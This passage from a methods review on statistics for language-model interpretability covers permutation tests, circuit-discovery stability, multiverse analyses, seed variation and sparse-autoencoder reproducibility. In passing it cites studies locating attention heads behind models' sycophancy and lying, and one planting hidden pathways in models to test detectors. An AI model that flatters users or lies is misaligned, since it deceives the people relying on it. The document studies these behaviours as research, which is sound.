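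To test whether three fine-tuning objectives lead to different trajectories, one paper permuted the objective labels of whole training runs. This can't work with one run per objective, because the test statistic sums the distances between all pairs of objectives and so stays the same when labels are swapped. The study therefore repeated the early part of training with three seeds for three of the models. Nine runs can be assigned to three labelled groups of three in 1,680 ways, and the paper gives the smallest attainable p-value as 1/1,681. But the statistic doesn't depend on which group has which label, so there are only 280 distinct groupings and the smallest p-value is about 1/280.

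The p-values were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998, which the paper interprets as no detectable difference between objectives early in training. If the shuffles matched the design, three values this high would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The values may be this high because runs with the same seed resemble one another even when their objectives differ. The real groups each contain one run per seed, so their averages would be closer together than those of most random groupings. Permuting objectives only among runs that share a seed would account for this, but it leaves just 36 distinct groupings.

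### Heads in the same layer

Layers differ in the size of their weights and activations, and heads with a given function are often concentrated in a few layers. A difference between two kinds of head can therefore come from the layers they are in. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* compares retrieval heads, which copy information from much earlier in the text, with all other heads. It compares their utility, defined as the size of the weights that produce a head's queries, the vectors it uses to search for relevant tokens.

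In LLaMA-2, 42 of the 1,024 heads are retrieval heads. Their utility is higher than that of the other heads (Cohen's d = 0.47), and a t-test that treats all heads as independent gives p = 0.000007. The study then shuffled the retrieval labels within each layer, keeping the number of retrieval heads per layer fixed, and p rose to 0.43. In two other models, effects of similar size remained significant under the same test but had opposite signs: d = −0.49 in Qwen2.5 (p = 0.0003) and d = 0.50 in OLMo-2 (p = 0.0001).

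An invented example shows how this can happen. The numbers are utilities.

| Layer | Retrieval heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 20 | 5, 6, 6 | 5 |

Retrieval heads have an average utility of 4.5 and the others 2.5, a difference of 2. But shuffling labels within each layer also gives an average difference of 2, because three of the four retrieval heads are in the layer where every head has high utility. The labels therefore don't help predict utility once the layer is known.

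The example also shows that shuffled differences need not centre on zero, so a two-sided test has to measure how far the real difference is from their centre. This may have affected the study's result for LLaMA-3.1, where d is 0.07 and p is 0.9998. The study counts this as no effect, but a p-value so close to 1 suggests that almost every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels did, which would be very unusual if the labels were irrelevant. Retrieval heads in that model may have lower utility than their neighbours in the same layer. The study's layer-adjusted correlation between utility and retrieval score is −0.15, which is consistent with this.

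Shuffling within layers also assumes that heads in a layer are interchangeable, which isn't quite true in many recent models because groups of heads share some of their weights. The study checked that retrieval heads don't simply fill whole groups. In Qwen2.5, each group has seven heads, and groups with at least one retrieval head contain 2.1 on average. Scattering the same number of retrieval heads at random over the model would give an average of about 1.25, so there is still some clustering, though part of it may reflect concentration in certain layers. A stricter test would shuffle whole groups within a layer, keeping each group's pattern of labels intact.

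The same approach works for overlap between two sets of heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the 15 heads of Gemma-2-2B that matter most for sycophancy with the 15 that matter most for lying, out of 208, and found 13 in common, where chance would give about one. Chance would give more if important heads of every kind sit in the same layers, so the paper shuffled head labels within layers. The overlap remained significant in all eight models, with p below 0.0001 in each. This rules out layer as the explanation, but the overlap could still arise if heads with unusually large outputs matter for almost any task.

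### Features in the same autoencoder

SAE features are trained together to reconstruct the same activations, so what each one represents depends on the others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features of one SAE, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fire on largely separate tokens, but their decoder directions are similar (cosine 0.74), and adding either one changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Counting them as two independent discoveries would probably overstate the evidence.

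Zhang and Wang asked whether dominant features, which account for the largest share of an SAE's activation, are harder to interpret than the rest. A language model read an explanation of each feature and ranked three texts by how strongly they should activate it. They sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs and used the SAE as the unit of analysis for their main test. For each SAE, they compared the model's average accuracy on the most dominant quarter of features with its average accuracy on the other three quarters.

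Accuracy averaged 61.8% for dominant features and 64.1% for the others. Dominant features had lower accuracy in 65.2% of SAEs (d = −0.278, p = 6.76 × 10⁻⁸ in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test). So the tendency is real across this collection, but small.

SAEs aren't fully independent of one another either, since many share a language model and a training recipe. Across the study's seven architectures, the accuracy gap between dominant and other features ranges from −5.9 to +1.7 points. Treating each architecture as one observation gives an average gap of −2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to 0.4. The data support a claim about SAEs like those tested, but they can't establish that a new architecture would have the same weakness. Zhang and Wang suspect that the two architectures without the deficit differ only because their default settings made them less sparse.

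### When a component is the right unit

Heads and features can serve as the sample when the claim is about the distribution of heads or features in one fixed model. Suppose a researcher draws 200 features at random from the 65,536 in an SAE, and 122 of them (61%) each match a single concept. The standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 68%. Joint training doesn't invalidate this interval, because the random draw makes the selections independent. The result generalises to the remaining features of that SAE, but not to another SAE, even one trained on the same model. If the researcher judged all 200 features on the same few documents, the result may not generalise to other documents either, since an unusual document can affect many features at once.

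Researchers usually measure every attention head in a model, so there are no unmeasured heads within it to generalise to. The difference in LLaMA-2 is a fact about its 1,024 heads, given the prompts used to identify the retrieval heads. A permutation test then shows only how often randomly rearranging the labels would produce a difference as large.

A valid permutation breaks the association under test and leaves other dependence intact.

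| Claim | Unit | What to shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects correct answers in new responses | Question | Labels, between whole questions |
| In this model, retrieval heads have higher utility than others in their layer | Head | Labels, within each layer |
| Dominant features are harder to interpret in SAEs of this kind | SAE | The sign of each SAE's difference |
| Fine-tuning objectives lead to different trajectories | Training run | Objectives, among runs with the same seed |

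Shuffling single tokens is correct when the question is about their order. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested whether features in deeper layers stay active longer only because they fire more often. They shuffled token positions within each sequence, which preserves how often a feature fires but breaks up its runs of consecutive activations, and the increase in duration with depth largely disappeared. The same shuffle would be wrong for testing whether two features fire together, because two slowly varying features can overlap for long stretches by chance. Pairing one feature's activations with the other's from a different document keeps the runs intact and breaks only the link between the features.

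## How much does a discovered circuit change when prompts or settings change?

In the invented experiment, a rule fixed in advance determines which head to ablate. Researchers searching for a circuit don't know beforehand which components matter, and their result is a set of connections instead of a number. The standard error formula s/√n doesn't apply to a set, and converting scores into a set can magnify small differences in the data.

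### From scores to a set

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. An edge joins two nodes if one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. A typical method scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores over prompts, and keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages. An edge's exact score is the indirect effect of patching it. Patching edges one at a time is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the outcome with respect to that activation. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the original input and the one used for patching.

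Suppose the cut-off is 0.100 and the standard error of each average is 0.010. An edge with a true average of 0.150 will practically always be included in the circuit. An edge at 0.101 will be included 54% of the time and one at 0.099 will be included 46% of the time, although the two are practically equal in importance. More prompts shrink the standard error, but with 32,491 edges there will nearly always be some close to the cut-off.

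The usual measure of agreement between circuits is the Jaccard index. If two circuits have k edges each and share m of them, the index is m/(2k − m). An index of 0.8 then means they share 89% of their edges, 0.5 means 67%, and 0.04 means 8%.

To bootstrap a circuit, researchers redraw the prompts, rerun the whole search each time, and record how often each edge appears. Write p_e for that frequency. Two independent searches find Σp_e edges each on average and share Σp_e², so their Jaccard index is roughly

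Σp_e² / (2Σp_e − Σp_e²).

Suppose ten edges always appear and twenty others each appear half the time, independently. Two circuits will then share, on average, 15 of the 25 edges found in either one, for a Jaccard index of about 0.6. The index alone doesn't show that half the edges in an average circuit always appear, so the frequency of each edge is worth reporting too. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small while varying data and settings together. Only 464 distinct edges appeared across these circuits. About half of those edges were in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80%.

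### Resampling the prompts

Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a noun) and greater-than (completing a span of years with a later year).

The study cited earlier found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts is often about half the mean, a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. The coefficient is often above 1 for EAP scores, which approximate these effects, so the approximation adds noise. These figures describe variation between individual prompts, which averaging reduces. With a coefficient of 1 and 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is only about 3% of the mean. A high coefficient therefore doesn't make a circuit unstable unless many edges also have average scores close to the cut-off.

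They then reran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard indices were 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799. These averages suggest that redrawing the same prompts changes a circuit more than rewording them does, but they cover different tasks because Méloux and colleagues considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. Their appendix gives separate results for each model and task, and the last two columns below average the five combinations that have all three kinds of resampling. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

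| Resampling | Jaccard, as published | Error, as published | Jaccard, five shared | Error, five shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

When the comparison uses the same tasks, the bootstrap looks even worse. The paraphrased circuits' advantage in error almost disappears, because it came from leaving out the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits failed most of the time.

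The bootstrap may also exaggerate the instability. Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, but bootstrap means still vary around the original mean about as much as the original mean varies around the truth. A bootstrap score therefore contains the original dataset's sampling error plus a similar error from redrawing. This doubles its variance around the truth, so more edges with no true effect cross a fixed cut-off. For example, if a model has 20 edges that always make the circuit and 200 with no true effect, and the cut-off is two standard errors from zero, circuits from fresh datasets each contain about 9 of the 200 and have a Jaccard index of about 0.54. Bootstrap circuits each contain about 31 and have an index of about 0.40. A rule that keeps a fixed number of edges can instead understate the instability, because all bootstrap samples share the original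 dataset's sampling error.

On IOI, the two Llama models had circuit errors of 0.66 and 0.69 with the bootstrap but 0.15 and 0.22 with new datasets. Repetition probably doesn't explain all of this gap, which is so large that the two procedures may differ in some other way. Where a generator can easily produce new prompts, new datasets show more directly what another researcher would find.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations passes, GPT-2 small on agreement, where all the circuits were identical. A single threshold is hard to defend because the index depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each keep a share q of the edges have an index of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.003 for 200 edges in GPT-2 small but 0.82 for circuits that keep 90% of the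 graph. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75, and some of the Llama circuits for IOI were that small. A paper that reports the index should also give the circuit size and the overlap expected by chance.

Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* repeated its search on three sets of prompts and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 in all four of its models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that part of the instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in activation. The paper's alternative weights the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. Across four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, drawn without replacement from about 10,000, the alternative gave circuits that overlapped at least as much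 as those from EAP-IG.

### Templates and wording

Better scoring doesn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues also identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks.

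The index of 0.80 for paraphrases does not necessarily contradict this, because it compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if no single prompt uses the resulting circuit. To support a claim about a task in general, experimenters should therefore treat the template as the cluster and redraw whole templates before each search. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

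How stable a circuit seems also depends on how a paper reports the overlap. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched for the components that affect a model's stated confidence, then reworded the question used to elicit it. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, and the paper presents this as evidence that the circuit isn't an artefact of one wording. These overlaps correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.43 to 0.67, which would not meet the proposed threshold.

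### Different edges, same performance

Circuits with different edges can behave similarly. Méloux and colleagues ran the circuit search in seven configurations on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of them produced circuits with errors of 0.19 or 0.20, yet the Jaccard index between these circuits and the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from circuits, drew its contrasting examples twice. The edges overlapped by 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on the other, but the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, respectively. Each vector averages over many features, so changing a few edges has little effect on it.

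Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough study of this question in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They study copying, where the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixes the bands. With three independent draws for each condition and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits. They found each circuit with ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one whose patching changes the output by less than a threshold.

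| Pythia model | Prompts used per search | Edges kept | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 256 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 256 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 128 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 96 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 64 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The "band-specific" edges are mostly general-purpose. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions, the smallest common core, and added the edges found in only one. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions nearly as much as on their own (last column). Circuits from the same band still overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that the model handles rare and common tokens differently. In the four larger models, keeping the edges found in at least three conditions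 recovers at least 99% of the accuracy that the smallest common core loses. A circuit from one draw also works about as well on another draw's test prompts as on its own.

Searches in the larger models used fewer prompts, because of memory limits, and kept a smaller share of edges. Keeping a smaller share lowers the overlap expected by chance, from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the largest. Because of these differences, the table isn't evidence that larger models have less stable circuits.

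The transfer test has 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage for the edges' own condition was 1.6 to 2.9 points and was significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to how they replaced activations outside the circuit, because the advantage shrinks to at most 1.2 points when they use zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models perform near chance, which leaves little room for any advantage. With average activations, the difference isn't significant, but the estimates for those three models are 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than in the original test. The data are consistent with a mostly shared mechanism but don't exclude some specialisation.

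A null result like this is more convincing if the method can find a difference known to exist. The researchers trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Six models learned the rules and passed an ablation test showing that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table on multi-layer perceptrons. The same pipeline detected the difference in all six. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The pipeline can therefore detect some differences, but two almost separate routes are far easier to detect than a slight specialisation within one.

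A replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The advantage for a circuit's own band ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points across the five models tested, and only Pythia-410M's was significant after correction for multiple testing.

### A multiverse of settings

In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat an analysis under every defensible combination of analytic choices and report how much the conclusion varies. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) did this for IOI in GPT-2 small to examine whether two competent auditors would give the same explanation of one model. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the seed that selects prompts. Of the 15,840 resulting combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule.

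A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model it lies and how large it is, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale defines the flip rate as the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is how many lead to statement c. F was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% for the nine statements that occurred. The most common statement placed a large circuit in early layers (41% of specifications), and the next placed a small circuit in late layers (28%).

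Much of this disagreement is about circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. It also matters that specifications survived unevenly, since 52% of those that remained used a single metric that the design had assigned to 25%. The 27.1% rate is better evidence about whether analysts would locate the behaviour in different places, and it is still high for an audit.

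Mahale also compared the circuits' answers, as a reply to the idea that different circuits implement one mechanism. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The agreement expected by chance was also about 60%, so κ was only 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Knowing which examples one circuit gets wrong therefore barely helps predict which ones another gets wrong.

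### What would reconcile the two results

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use different standards of functional similarity. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly test whether a circuit from one condition is accurate on another, while Mahale tests whether two circuits make the same mistakes. Circuits can be accurate across conditions and still make different mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues do report that pairs of circuits agree on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but they don't correct this figure for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two circuits are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Average accuracies in those models range from 0.88 to 0.96, so the expected agreement is 79% to 92%, about the same as the reported agreement.

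The two studies also vary different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues change the inputs and hold the settings fixed, while Mahale changes the ablation, the counterfactual and the metric. Those three choices are parts of the estimand, so some of Mahale's flips reflect a change in the quantity being estimated rather than sampling instability. Papers and audits should still state these choices. Standardising the seed alone lowers Mahale's flip rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy, whereas many of Mahale's smallest circuits are right only about half the time and may not perform the task.

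A decisive experiment would fix the estimand, keep only accurate circuits of similar size, and score all of them on the same prompts with the same ablation. It would report both transfer and κ, and use circuits from repeated searches with identical settings as a reference. It would also report the correlation between two circuits' logit differences across prompts, since accurate circuits make few mistakes to compare. If that correlation were high, the low κ would probably come from prompts with nearly tied answers. If it were low even among accurate circuits, describing them as "one mechanism" would be too strong.

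### Overlaps are not independent

A hundred circuits form 4,950 pairs, but each circuit belongs to 99 of them, and one unusual circuit lowers all 99 overlaps. Treating the pairs as the sample is pseudoreplication. If N circuits are independent and the overlaps of two pairs that share a circuit correlate at ρ, the variance of the mean overlap exceeds the naive value by a factor of

1 + 2(N − 2)ρ.

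This is another design effect. With 100 circuits and ρ = 0.2, it equals 40.2, so the 4,950 pairs provide about as much information as 123 independent pairs.

The remedy is to resample whatever produced the circuits and recompute all the pairs each time. Mahale resamples specifications rather than the 28.6 million pairs they form. A circuit drawn twice forms a pair with itself, whose Jaccard index is 1. This hardly matters with thousands of circuits, but with four, a quarter of the pairs in a bootstrap sample match a circuit with itself, so a true mean of 0.60 appears as 0.70. For this reason, Mahale declined to give intervals for groups of two to five specifications. Researchers can drop these self-pairs or use the jackknife, which leaves out one circuit at a time.

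For the agreement task, Bayat Makou and colleagues shuffled the three band labels within each draw, because circuits from one draw share test data. The labels can be ordered six ways in each of the three draws, which gives 6³ = 216 arrangements, so no p-value can be below 1/216, however many pairs of circuits they compare.

Even the right resampling captures only the variation included in the study design. Extra bootstrap circuits, like the overlapping subsamples of activations, add no new prompts. Mahale's interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because the grid of specifications is large. The specifications are a designed list, not a random sample of analysts, so Mahale calculates no p-values across them and limits the interval to this grid. Any generalisation to other models or tasks would rest on one model and one task.

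*CIRCUS* (2026) classifies individual edges rather than whole circuits. It labels each edge as core, contingent or noise based on how often the edge appears across a family of configurations. These frequencies depend on the chosen family, as the paper acknowledges, so adding another ablation method could move an edge from core to contingent.

### What a stability certificate covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) replace an observed frequency with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. If it is absent from more than that fraction, they certify it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out.

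Suppose somebody edits r examples. With probability p^r, a run deletes all of the edited examples, and it then sees exactly the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's frequency by at most 1 − p^r. A frequency above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5, which gives

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For images, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with p = 0.99 and τ = 0.90, r is 50 out of 100 prompts.

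The proof guarantees less than the theorem states. It shows that a certified component would still win a majority vote after r edits. But the component's frequency could fall from above 90% to just over 50%, and the method would then abstain and drop it. Components on which the method abstained have no guarantee and could enter after an edit. So the proof doesn't establish that the certified circuit as a whole stays the same.

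The largest radii also require deleting nearly all the prompts. At p = 0.99, a run keeps one of the 100 prompts on average, and it keeps none 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Unless the implementation redraws empty runs, an edge can exceed a 90% threshold only if the search also selects it when given no data. A search that ignored its data would get a perfect certificate, so a stability result needs an accuracy result alongside it. Anani and colleagues report that their certified IOI circuit keeps 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges and answers every test prompt correctly, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needs 30% of the edges to do the same.

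A radius of 50 would cover a typical bootstrap sample of 100 prompts, which replaces about 37 of them, but not a completely new dataset, which may replace all 100. The guarantee also holds only for the search settings that produced the circuit, so changing the ablation or the metric requires a new certificate.

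## What does a random seed vary, and how many runs are enough?

To study how a circuit would differ in another network trained by the same recipe, researchers usually change the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of "random" choices a program makes. Redrawing prompts can't show this difference. Programs make random choices at many stages, and a seed may affect any of them, so "three seeds" can mean three trained models, or one model and three shuffles of the same data.

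### Kinds of seed

| What the seed changes | What stays fixed | What the spread across seeds describes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order in pretraining | The recipe | The pretraining recipe |
| Newly added weights and data order in fine-tuning | The pretrained model | The fine-tuning recipe, applied to that model |
| Initial weights of an SAE or probe | The model and its activations | The tool, applied to that model |
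| Choice of prompts, or the split into training and test sets | The model, and often the pool of data | The choice or division of prompts |
| Sampling of generated text | The model and the prompts | Noise in the answers to those prompts |

Only changing the seed in the first row produces new pretrained networks. A seed can also select the random directions in a matched control, and changing that seed doesn't change the model either.

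Even within a row, the effect of a seed depends on the code. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found that the seed they set for one fine-tuned model fixed the order of the data but not the initial values of the added weights. For later runs they set the seed before building the model, so it fixed both. In another of their training programs, the seed changed only the initial weights, and the data order stayed the same. Papers should therefore list what each seed controls.

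### Three reshuffles are not three models

Cho and colleagues ran their probes for correct answers with three seeds, which controlled the division into training and test sets, the assignment of questions to folds, and the text sampled for an uncertainty baseline. The seeds did not change the 11 trained models. Cho and colleagues then compared probes with entropy using paired t-tests across seeds. In five-fold cross-validation, every question is in a test fold once per seed, so the three averages cover the same questions. A t-test on them tests whether the result would hold under another shuffle, but readers probably want to know whether it would hold for new questions. The steering experiments used one seed and 617 held-out examples, which is a better basis for generalizing to new examples.

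Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether interventions can produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their abstract mentions "three seeds for the larger models". Those models are three public checkpoints at fixed versions, so the nine combinations of model and seed include only three networks. A new seed can change the directions of the planted pathways or the sampled interventions, which is useful for testing a detector but doesn't show whether the results would hold if the models were retrained.

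In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio worked out how much reshuffled splits can overstate the evidence. Suppose a researcher divides one dataset at random J times, and the J results have variance S². The ordinary t-test takes the variance of their mean to be S²/J, as if each split used new data. If the results from two splits actually correlate at ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J, where σ² is the variance of one result. Meanwhile S² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the splits have in common doesn't make them differ. The true variance therefore exceeds the ordinary estimate by a factor of

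1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ).

Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the share of the data in the test set. This gives the corrected variance

S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train).

With 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, the standard error should be 1.3 times the ordinary one for three splits and 5.1 times for 100 splits. More splits reduce the first term but not the second. The correction assumes that each split has its own random test set, so it is too small when three rounds of full cross-validation test every question three times.

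### Resampling runs and inputs together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished claims about a model from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips. On most benchmark tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse on a question-answering test. Small differences in the training setup may explain some of these differences in scores, so they can't be attributed to chance alone.

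To describe the procedure, they use the average performance over all seeds it could have had. An estimate of this average has error from the limited number of runs and from the limited test set. Their Multi-Bootstrap handles both:

1. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement.
2. Draw as many test examples as there are, with replacement, and use this one draw for every run.
3. Average the score over the drawn runs and examples.
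4. Repeat many times, and take the interval from the spread of the averages.

The second step matters because an example that is hard for one run tends to be hard for the others. If we drew examples separately for each run, these shared errors would average out and the interval would be too narrow. In the invented experiment, the inputs to redraw are whole templates.

When an intervention applies to an existing model, as ablation does, each altered model can be paired with the intact model from the same run. The Multi-Bootstrap keeps each pair together and resamples the difference between the two models. If the two conditions come from separately trained models, they are not paired this way, and Sellam and colleagues treat their errors as uncorrelated. The resulting interval is too wide if the errors are positively correlated and too narrow if they are negatively correlated, though Sellam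 and colleagues consider negative correlation unlikely.

The method can't make up for having too few runs. With only five runs, its interval is too narrow, as it is with five templates, so a t interval is safer.

Some runs can also be outliers, which a standard deviation describes poorly. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. A seed changes the initial weights and also the training sequences, because the program shuffles documents before joining and cutting them. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of the same size, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and only these two had sudden spikes in training loss. *PolyPythias* flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean on some task. This rule can easily miss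 outliers, since they inflate the standard deviation. If two of ten runs were equally bad and the other eight were identical, each bad run would be only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean.

Runs with similar accuracy could still answer individual questions differently. By the end of training, the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between two runs' multiple-choice answers was about 0.5. A finding about a model's average accuracy may therefore hold in another run even if a finding about a particular question does not.

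### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and retrain the tool they use to study it, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B.

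Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly well when it would be active. So failing to find a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

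Every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. This may partly explain why an earlier study succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers of these models.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again with the data order fixed. For each feature in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder direction. This share averaged about 75%, so two SAEs typically had about three quarters of their features in common. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, the SAE size and the matching rule all differ. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training shrank this unstable group, but it levelled off at around 8%.

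Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fire. An older SAE design that penalises total activation had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained only 83% of the variance in activations, compared with 89% for the main design.

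The unstable features were more reproducible as a group. Any two perpendicular lines in a plane can serve as its axes, so two SAEs could find the same plane but choose different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the individual features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for another SAE's unstable features. Some overlap is inevitable, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well in others, which is stronger evidence. A reported claim about a subspace may therefore hold after retraining even when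 a claim about a single feature in it does not.

### Reseeding the test or the training

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured two kinds of noise in SAE benchmarks. In the first experiment, he ran each benchmark five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. If a score has standard deviation s over five such runs, two SAEs with one score each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor is 2.78 × √2, where 2.78 is the critical value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom and √2 accounts for the difference between two scores having twice the variance of one.

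For a benchmark that predicts labels in 113 datasets from five SAE features, s was 0.002 and the threshold was 0.008. For another benchmark, which checks whether ablating 50 features damages only the intended probe, s was 0.021 and the threshold was 0.083. That threshold is almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Averaging three evaluation runs for each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to 1.5s.

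These thresholds don't cover the variation from retraining. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, with three training seeds for each. On nine of the 34 metrics, every seed gave a different winner. If the variants were equally good and the scores pure noise, this would happen 37.5% of the time, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a metric is worthless. In the more informative variance analysis, only seven metrics could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from chance. A difference of 0.01 on the first benchmark could therefore be real for two particular SAEs but provide little evidence about their designs, because a claim about designs needs the training run as its unit of analysis.

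### Fine-tuning compared with its own reruns

Many studies compare a base model with one fine-tuned version and attribute the difference to the training method. Chen and colleagues compared that difference with the difference between two fine-tuning runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, trains on scores for the model's own answers.

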